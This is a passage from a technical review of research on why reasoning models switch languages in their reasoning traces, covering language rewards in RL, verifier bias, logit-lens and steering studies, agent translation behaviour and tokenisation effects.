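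| 1 or 0.1 in the target language, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | Ukrainian |

The fourth row is close to DeepSeek-R1's reward, to which Guo and colleagues directly added the share of words in the target language. If a correct answer earns 1, a complete switch can't increase the expected reward, however much it improves accuracy, but a short switch can. A trace with 3% of its words in English loses only 0.03, so its expected reward is higher if those words raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 3 percentage points.

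A strict reward can also leave the model with little to learn from. If the model never solves a problem in Ukrainian, GRPO has no correct Ukrainian response to reinforce. To address this, *LANG* (2026) gives the model hints during training and removes them later for low-resource languages. When the hints are removed depends on how many questions have at least one response with a positive advantage.

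The loss in accuracy varies a lot between studies. Llama lost 8 to 9 points in Ukrainian compared with the version that switched to English. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports that Magistral, another reasoning model, became much more consistent, with minimal loss, after training with a language reward and a small amount of multilingual data. A language reward probably lowers accuracy less when the model already reasons well in the target language, because English then offers less of an advantage.

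### Errors in the verifier

GRPO responds to the gap in reward, which can differ from the gap in accuracy if the automatic checker makes mistakes. In *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR*, Zhou, Jiang and Zhou (2026) had three models solve the same 80 mathematics problems in English, Japanese and Chinese, then compared an exact-match checker with a more careful one.

For Qwen3-8B, the exact-match checker rejected 64.2% of the correct answers to the Japanese problems, but only 12.2% for English and 7.3% for Chinese. It rejected nearly all of those Japanese answers because the model had put the number in angle brackets. The model's true accuracy was 94.8% in English and 75.0% in Japanese, a gap of about 20 points. The checker's mistakes would have widened the gap to 56 points, with only 83% of the English responses and 27% of the Japanese ones earning the reward.

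This does not necessarily push the model towards reasoning in English. Zhou and colleagues compared prompts in different languages, while GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. On a Japanese problem, the checker would favour English reasoning only if the model used angle brackets less often when reasoning in English than in Japanese. The bias can also work against English. For Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the checker rejected more correct answers in English than in Japanese or Chinese.

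### Returning to English

Li, Li and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of the reward. On competition mathematics problems, the released Qwen3-4B almost always reasoned in the problem's language if that was Chinese or Russian, and almost never if it was Spanish, French or Arabic. They first fine-tuned the model on 43,218 traces in these five languages and English, after which it reasoned in the problem's language 99.4% of the time, averaged over the five languages other than English.

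They started two runs from this model with PPO, an older relative of GRPO that uses a second model to estimate the expected reward instead of comparing a group of responses. In the run that rewarded only correct answers, the model reasoned in the problem's language 8.7% of the time by the end. In the other, which also rewarded language, first with the additive formula and then with the gated one, it did so 99.8% of the time.

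The two models were almost equally accurate, at 60.5% and 60.1%, and neither was more accurate than before reinforcement learning. The model therefore stopped using the other languages without any lasting gain in accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models switch to English simply because it lets them solve more problems.

The switch to English may have happened because the fine-tuned model often failed to finish its traces in other languages. After fine-tuning, 21.1% of those traces got stuck in a loop or ran out of space, compared with 3.2% in English. English responses may therefore have received higher rewards at first because they were more likely to reach an answer. Both runs later almost eliminated unfinished traces, which may have removed the advantage of English, but a model that had already switched would by then have had few responses in other languages to reinforce.

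Li, Li and colleagues describe this as a return to English, but the model used English more than its released version did. An average of 8.7% over five languages means that it must also have reasoned mostly in English about Chinese problems, Russian problems or both, which the released version rarely did. Each run used a single random seed, and the two runs differed in length and other settings, but these differences are unlikely to account for a gap of 91 points.

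The switch isn't inevitable, however. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA to reason in Greek. They then trained one with RLVR, without rewarding language, and it still reasoned in the language of the question 98.2% of the time. The Japanese model in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* also went through fine-tuning and then GRPO with rewards for format and correctness, and all its traces were in Japanese. (The test counted any trace containing hiragana, a Japanese script, so it could have missed some English.)

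The Greek model may have kept its language because it hardly ever produced English. Before reinforcement learning, even when it was told to think in English, it did so less than half the time. But Li, Li and colleagues' model also reasoned almost entirely in the problem's language at the start, and it switched anyway. The models also differed in size, languages, fine-tuning and training length, so we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered.

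### Amplifying a habit or creating one

In most of these results, reinforcement learning amplified something the model already did. Qwen2.5-32B sometimes switched language on Chinese problems before any RLVR, and the model that became Tina-Open-RS1 already mixed languages in a quarter of its responses. OLMo could already solve many of the Chinese problems when they were given in English.

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect on habits other than the choice of language. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that the Qwen2.5-Math models solved problems either by writing Python code or by reasoning in words. During reinforcement learning, they moved almost entirely to words. This improved their results on AIME and MATH500, where words had worked better from the start, but lowered them on Minerva, where code had worked better. A model can similarly adopt English because it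 helps with most of the training problems, and then use it where another language would be better.

Getting a model to reason in a new language through reinforcement learning seems much harder than strengthening its use of one it already reasons in. Before fine-tuning, the models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos used never reasoned in Greek in 1,000 traces, even when the question was in Greek. A reward for Greek reasoning would have had nothing to reinforce until fine-tuning taught the models to reason in Greek.

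Tests can easily miss a language that a model rarely reasons in. Suppose a model reasons in English about one Ukrainian question in 500. A test with 100 questions would probably miss this, and greedy decoding might never reveal it. But training on 6,000 questions with eight responses each would produce about 96 English traces in a single pass through the data. If those traces were correct more often than the Ukrainian ones, GRPO could begin to reinforce them, and reasoning in English would seem to be a new behavior.

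## Whether written reasoning follows the hidden layers

Park and colleagues observed Llama's reasoning change from Ukrainian to English during reinforcement learning, but they measured only the written reasoning. Supporting the exposure claim also requires evidence that the written reasoning follows the middle layers.

### The same scripts in the layers and the text

In May 2025, Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to see which scripts a model favoured at each layer, and compared these with the scripts in its reasoning traces. For Hindi and Arabic prompts, the correlations between the two across difficulty levels ranged from 0.72 to 0.996. The traces tended to contain more of a script at the difficulty levels where the layers favoured it more.

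These correlations are less decisive than they look because each rests on at most seven data points, one for each difficulty level of the knights-and-knaves puzzles, which have two to eight islanders. With seven points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the lowest one is not significant.

Difficulty could also affect both measures separately. Suppose that the share of Latin script at difficulty *d* is $x_d$ in the layers and $y_d$ in the traces, and that both rise in a straight line:

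$$x_d = a_1 + b_1 d, \qquad y_d = a_2 + b_2 d \qquad (b_1, b_2 > 0)$$

The correlation is then exactly 1, even if the layers' preference has no influence on the text. A better test would compare traces from the same puzzle, to see whether those that switch to English are the ones in which the middle layers favoured English beforehand.

Some of the match is also built into the method. In the last layer, the lens gives the model's prediction for the next token, so readings taken there while the model writes its trace must agree with the trace, apart from the randomness of sampling. The trace can also affect the hidden layers. Once a model has written a few English sentences, it predicts more English, and its middle layers will probably show this.

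The comparison is between scripts, so it can't distinguish an English pivot from a Spanish one, and Han characters could be Chinese or Japanese.

Wang and colleagues also measured how much language mixing increases when a model learns to reason. The average entropy of the languages in the output was 0.07 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.23 for the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If these values are in bits, they correspond to texts with about 1% and 4% of their lines in a second language. The distilled model had no reinforcement learning of its own, so the result shows that imitating a reasoning model can increase language mixing. It does not show that a reward exposed something in Llama's layers.

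Both versions also share their original pretraining, so Llama's pretraining mix can't explain the difference by itself. Bayazit and colleagues found that ordinary instruction tuning hardly changes the latent language. Mixing more than tripled after distillation, and if distillation affects the latent language as little as instruction tuning does, the latent language stayed about the same.

### English-like states behind other languages

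A model can have English-like hidden states in its middle layers and still write in another language. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined such a case in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*. They gave three distilled DeepSeek models, with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. They began each trace with a phrase in the language of the prompt, which kept the reasoning in that language.

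Their main question was how much of the reasoning happens without being written down. To find out, they cut each trace off at various points and made the model answer immediately. If *r* is the fraction of the trace that remains, *a*(*r*) is the model's accuracy at that point, and *g*(*r*) is the share of its correct answers that already appear in the visible text. The latent reasoning score counts only the correct answers that the model could not have copied:

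$$\text{LRS} = \int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

For example, if the model answers 50% of the problems correctly after seeing a third of the trace, and a fifth of those answers already appear in the text, that point contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

On MGSM's grade-school problems, the largest model scored 0.53 in English, 0.51 in German and 0.45 in Chinese, but only 0.30 in Swahili and Telugu. Even with no trace, it solved about 20% of the problems at the first attempt in English, French and Chinese. Some of these correct answers came from memory. When Liu and colleagues changed one number in problems that the models could solve without a trace, the models still gave the old answer about 30% of the time, though that answer was still right in roughly a tenth of these edits. But the models usually solved more than 70% of the same problems when reworded, so they weren't just recognising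 the original text.

On AIME competition problems, no language scored above 0.06, so the models had rarely worked out the answer before writing it. This matters for the exposure claim because a model trained with GRPO learns most from problems it sometimes gets wrong. If the model needs its written steps to solve those problems, the quality of its written Hindi or English can directly affect the reward, whatever language its middle layers favour.

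Liu and colleagues then used the logit lens to track how highly each layer ranked the first token of the correct answer, and the curves were very similar in all 11 languages. They also compared the hidden state at the end of each shortened trace with the state for the same problem in English. The similarity was high for German, Chinese and other high-resource languages, and lower for Japanese and Telugu. For German, it stayed high even when the model got the problem wrong, so a shared correct answer can't be the only reason for the similarity. For Thai, the states were closer to English mainly when the answer was right.

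They conclude that the models reason along an English-centred path. The traces remained in German or Chinese throughout, so if they are right, an English pivot can operate without appearing in the text.

The evidence for a path centred on English is weaker than the evidence for a shared one. The answers are numbers, which look the same in every language, so the lens curves can't show English words. For the similarity measure, the researchers compared each language's closeness to English with its average closeness to the other languages. That average includes Swahili and Telugu, which would lower it. German might therefore be as close to Spanish as to English, as one would expect if the concept space had no centre.

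The pattern also changed with training. Nemotron-32B, which Liu and colleagues describe as trained with reinforcement learning, was more accurate on shortened English traces than the distilled model of the same size, but its latent reasoning score on MGSM was only 0.11. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of the trace and then kept checking it. The score excludes answers already written in the text, so the low value doesn't mean that the model computed less internally.

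### Two models that differ in the last layers

*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* compared hidden layers with written language more closely by applying the lens to three related 8-billion-parameter models: the original Qwen3, a Swallow version with further pretraining on Japanese, and the Japanese-reasoning model built from that version. On English science questions, the first two never used Japanese in their traces and the third always did.

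At the first token of the trace, the original Qwen3 shifted towards English at an earlier layer than Swallow and the Japanese-reasoning model. Those two had similar curves through most of the network and separated only in the last few layers, where Swallow shifted to English tokens and the Japanese-reasoning model to non-English tokens. The paper concludes that Japanese reasoning is more than a surface effect, because non-English tokens appear from relatively early layers. But Swallow also had these tokens and still wrote in English, so the balance of English and non-English tokens in the middle layers did not determine the language of the trace.

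The curves can't separate Japanese from Chinese, so they may miss a difference between the models. The researcher inspected the tokens by hand and found that many of Swallow's were Chinese, while those of the Japanese-reasoning model seemed mostly Japanese from the early layers onwards. Training may have changed which Asian language was more common in the middle layers without changing the overall share of English.

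The same project also shows that pretraining limits how much a reward can change the language of reasoning. The original Qwen3 received the same initial fine-tuning on Japanese reasoning and the same reward for Japanese, but not the extra pretraining. After 4,000 steps of GRPO, 6 of 192 traces contained Japanese, and after 15,000 steps it was still 6. All six were responses to prompts that asked for Japanese. The Swallow-based model switched completely to Japanese within a few hundred steps.

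This is some of the better evidence that pretraining and reinforcement learning jointly determine the language of a trace, but it doesn't show that the latent language connects the two. Further pretraining on Japanese text also makes a model better at writing Japanese, and the reward can reinforce that ability.

### Moving the hidden states towards English

To find out whether the middle layers cause the switch, one can change the language signal in them and see what happens to the text. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Less Language is More*, did this with ten models and 11 languages. They averaged the last-token hidden states for each language and separated the averages into a part common to all languages and a few directions along which the languages differ. If the columns of the matrix $M_s$ are those directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, then

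$$\hat{h} = h - \lambda\, M_s M_s^{\top} h$$

removes the language-specific part of a hidden state. With λ = 1 it disappears completely, with a smaller λ it becomes weaker, and with a negative λ it becomes stronger.

When they removed this part in Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden states for other languages moved towards the English ones, while the English states hardly moved. The more they removed, the more often the model responded in English to prompts in French, Japanese, Thai and Swahili. Even the Chinese states moved towards English, although Chinese is one of Qwen's two main pretraining languages.

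*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) found the same fallback in small Qwen and Llama models, using 1.26 million generated texts. Without the language signal, the models wrote in English regardless of the prompt. Adding a signal for Chinese or Spanish made them switch from English to that language, whereas random changes of the same size had almost no effect. The layer at which a model committed to a language depended on the language pair.

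These results suggest that a model's hidden default to English could appear in its written reasoning if reinforcement learning weakened the signal for the prompt's language. But the researchers weakened the signal themselves, and neither study shows that rewarding correct answers also weakens it.

When Zhao and colleagues intervened in the lower and middle layers, accuracy generally improved and the output mostly stayed in its usual language. When they intervened in the upper layers, both the reasoning and the final response switched away from the prompt's language much more often. This agrees with Qian and Scherrer's finding that models select most output languages in the late layers.

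For their main tests, Zhao and colleagues therefore removed the language-specific part in the middle layers and restored it in higher layers. Average accuracy on MGSM rose in all ten models, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. The share of output in the prompt's language fell by at most 0.14 points in any model, and in QwQ-32B it rose from 56.4% to 60.5%, so the gains can't come from the models writing more English. Strengthening the language-specific part lowered accuracy, particularly in QwQ-32B.

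In the three Qwen3 models, the share in the prompt's language was between 27.2% and 27.8% before the intervention. Three languages out of 11 is 27.3%, so these models probably used the prompt's language for three languages and almost never for the other eight. This would fit the released Qwen3-4B that Li, Li and colleagues tested, which kept to Chinese and Russian but not to Spanish, French or Arabic. Removing the language-specific part from the middle layers hardly changed the share, which is hard to explain if those layers choose the language of the text.

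Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, added a vector in a middle layer that moved the hidden state towards the one for English reasoning, and a second vector in a later layer that moved it back towards the user's language. They computed the first vector by averaging the differences between the model's English and non-English solutions to the same problems, and the second from instructions to answer in one language or the other.

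Across six models, three of which also process images, accuracy in languages other than English rose by an average of 5.48%, and the share of responses in the user's language rose by 3.78%. Li, Feng and colleagues added the second vector because they expected the first to produce English output on its own. That expectation is consistent with the exposure claim, but their results show that a model's middle layers can become more English while its text becomes less English.

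### Agents that write the translation down

An English pivot can also show in a model's actions. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Mukherjee, Bali and Sitaram, 2026) studied models working as agents, which solve a task in steps and call tools such as a calculator or a search function. The agents received the same tasks in up to 41 languages and wrote a short thought before each action. On the tasks adapted from public tests, every model that reliably followed the format used translation more than any other tool. About 99% of the characters in the thoughts were plain ASCII (unaccented Latin letters, digits and common punctuation), even when the task was in Hindi, Tamil or Odia.

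Mukherjee and colleagues then told two of the models to write their thoughts in the language of the task. For tasks in non-Latin scripts, Gemma-3-27B used a non-Latin script in its thoughts only 0.79% of the time. Sarvam-M, which specialises in Indian languages, did so 0.08% of the time. The researchers conclude that prompting can't switch the pivot off.

One kind of instruction is not enough evidence for such a strong conclusion. Qi and colleagues also found that instructions alone often failed, but starting the trace with a sentence in the requested language nearly always worked. The agents also had to follow a fixed format with English labels such as "Thought" and "Action", which may have made them more likely to continue in English. A model can therefore fail to follow an instruction about language even if its middle layers don't make it write in English.

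To test what the translation step does, Mukherjee and colleagues removed the translation tool from four models and measured how similar each model's sequences of actions were across languages. When sequences were matched for length, removing the tool lowered consistency on four of the six sets of tasks in each of the three models that translated most, and on only one in Sarvam-M, which translated least. Before this matching, removing the tool had seemed to make the models more consistent, because it also shortened the sequences, and short sequences agree more often by chance.

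The effect isn't entirely clear even in the first three models. The researchers matched for length in two ways, and with all the tasks pooled, the two methods gave opposite results for Llama-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The models also replaced the missing tool with others, such as summarising or searching, which can produce English text too.

In a second experiment, models had to translate tasks in other languages before solving them. Mukherjee and colleagues predicted that this would most help models that did not already translate first, and chose two of the four models to test the prediction. The results were in the predicted direction. Consistency improved on five of the six task sets for each of the two models that had translated first least often, and on three and two sets for the other two.

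The written translation therefore seems to affect what the agents do. The researchers present this as the behavioural counterpart of the pivot that Wendler and colleagues found with the logit lens, but didn't examine any hidden states. The agents may translate because English-like middle layers make English easier to write, or because they learned from training examples that translating first works well for Hindi tasks. The tools were also only symbolic (the models wrote calls that no program carried out), so an agent in ordinary use might rely on translation more or less than these did.

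### Languages that an English pivot does not predict

English reasoning about a Hindi task is at least consistent with an English pivot. The reports about OpenAI's o1 in January 2025 described the opposite, a switch away from English. Gizmodo quotes a user who asked on 5 January why the model was thinking in Chinese, and another who asked the same about a conversation of five or more messages, none of them in Chinese. According to TechSpot, o1 would begin reasoning in English, change to Chinese, Persian or another language, and then answer in English. Users noticed this in both simple counting tasks and complex problems.

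An English pivot does not explain why a model would switch from English when the question and the answer are both in English. A second pivot in Chinese might explain switches to Chinese, but not to Persian. The reports are hard to interpret because OpenAI showed users a summary of o1's reasoning and kept the full trace hidden. Some of the Chinese might have been introduced in the summary. Luca Soldaini, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told reporters that no one could verify explanations of this behaviour in such an opaque system.

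Open models give better evidence, and they appear to switch away from English only rarely. The larger models that Li and colleagues compared almost never switched languages on English problems, although the small Tina model eventually mixed languages in all its English responses. Lin and Jurgens left English prompts out of their measurements because such prompts seldom lead to mixing.

Lin and Jurgens found traces written mostly in Chinese for Arabic, Hindi and Thai prompts, which are harder to reconcile with an English pivot. They compare this behaviour to bilingual people switching to their stronger language when they have trouble expressing something in the weaker one. That could explain why a model switches away from Hindi, but not why a model that is strong in both English and Chinese would switch to Chinese.

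The choice might depend on which models produced the traces. Lin and Jurgens collected 7,000 traces, about 50 for each combination of model, language and dataset. They therefore covered about 140 of the 1,890 possible combinations of their 15 models, 18 languages and seven datasets. If models trained on a lot of Chinese text produced a larger share of the Arabic, Hindi and Thai traces than of the French ones, the difference between prompt languages would partly reflect differences between models.

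Persian and Spanish also appear in traces for Arabic prompts. The language identifier may have mislabeled some Arabic as Persian, since Persian uses a version of the Arabic script and a short line may fit both. That error is less likely for Spanish, which is also neither the usual pivot nor a close relative of Arabic.

### Training data that pairs languages

Faulty training examples can make a model write in an unexpected language, even without any reward for correct reasoning. Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, using a new way of reading hidden states. One copy of the model learns to describe a hidden state in words, and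 a second copy learns to reconstruct the state from that description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must contain much of the information in the state.

In one conversation that mentioned vodka, the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a Russian speaker writing in English. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions consistently mentioned the new language well before the model wrote anything in it.

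These clues led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. Training on such examples would teach the model to look for signs that an English prompt was translated from another language and to answer in that language.

The hidden states and the text matched here, as expected under the exposure claim, and the signal appeared in the hidden states first. But the signal was for Russian or Arabic, which do not dominate the model's pretraining. It seems to have represented a guess about the user more than the language in which the model processed meaning. A match between the layers and the text can therefore come from a fine-tuning error unrelated to a pivot.

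The case concerns replies, not reasoning traces, and descriptions of this kind sometimes contain false details. The researchers could check their explanation because they had access to the training data. No one outside OpenAI could test explanations for o1's language switching. Ted Xiao of Google DeepMind suggested that AI companies buy expert reasoning examples from data-labelling firms, many of them based in China. If some of those examples contained Chinese reasoning about English questions, o1 could have learned to switch by imitating them.

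### Random sampling and long token vectors

Random sampling may be a simpler explanation for stray words in another language. A model draws each token at random from its predicted probabilities, so it will occasionally pick an unlikely one from the wrong language. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how much this explains by having Qwen3-8B translate into languages that don't use the Latin script and examining the points where a token from another language was among the candidates.

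The wrong-language token was already the model's highest-scoring option in 56.74% of these cases, so random sampling can explain less than half of them. But a token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases, so the model had rarely failed to identify the intended language and had just scored the wrong token slightly too high.

Part of the reason lies in the unembedding matrix. A token's score depends on the length of its row as well as the row's direction:

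$$z_t = u_t \cdot h = \lVert u_t \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos(u_t, h)$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that a hidden state has a length of 100 and a cosine of 0.10 with both an English token's row and a Thai token's row. If the English row has a length of 1.5 and the Thai row 1.3, the scores are 15 and 13, and the English token is about seven times as probable. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have rows among the longest 5%, compared with 4.61% of Latin-script tokens and 0.14% of tokens from other scripts.

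The logit lens uses the same unembedding matrix that the model uses to produce the written trace. A token with a long row in that matrix is more likely to appear both in the lens readings from the middle layers and in the trace. Some of the match that Wang and colleagues found between the two could therefore come from the shared matrix rather than from a preference for English or Chinese in the hidden states.

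When Zhang and colleagues divided out the length of the rows at one such point, the wrong-language tokens disappeared from the top ten. They then trained a small network to read the final hidden state and block tokens from scripts that didn't belong. In a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, the network reduced the share of translations with stray Latin characters from 4.4% to 0.4%, and the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 1.0% to zero. It didn't change the model's weights or hurt its performance.

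Row length can't explain switches between English and Chinese, because both languages have many long rows. The blocking network is designed to block stray tokens and always allows the script of the preceding word, so it wouldn't end an English passage that had already begun. Random sampling is unlikely to produce long passages by itself, but it can supply the first English responses that reinforcement learning then makes more common. That would explain why Park and colleagues could keep Llama mostly in Ukrainian by making its sampling less random during training.

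### The cost of a long trace

TechSpot also quotes Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face, who prefers doing arithmetic in Chinese because each digit is one syllable. Models don't pronounce digits, so for them the equivalent of syllable count would be the number of tokens a language needs.

A length limit can favour short traces even when the reward depends only on correct answers. Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens in English and 9,000 in Hindi, and training cuts every response off at 8,000. The Hindi solution can never earn the reward, even if every step is right. Reinforcement learning would then make English more common even if the middle layers played no part. The model that Li, Li and colleagues fine-tuned gives this idea some support, since its non-English traces looped or ran out of space far more often than its English ones.

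Some models could also use Chinese rather than Hindi or Thai because Chinese takes fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues count 27,658 Chinese and Japanese tokens in Qwen3's vocabulary, but only 19,257 for all other non-Latin scripts together, so the model has to split words in those scripts into smaller pieces. However, the vocabulary has 94,666 Latin-script tokens, so token count does little to explain the use of Chinese over English. It also doesn't explain why o1 reasoned in Persian about an English question, because Persian text usually takes more tokens than English.
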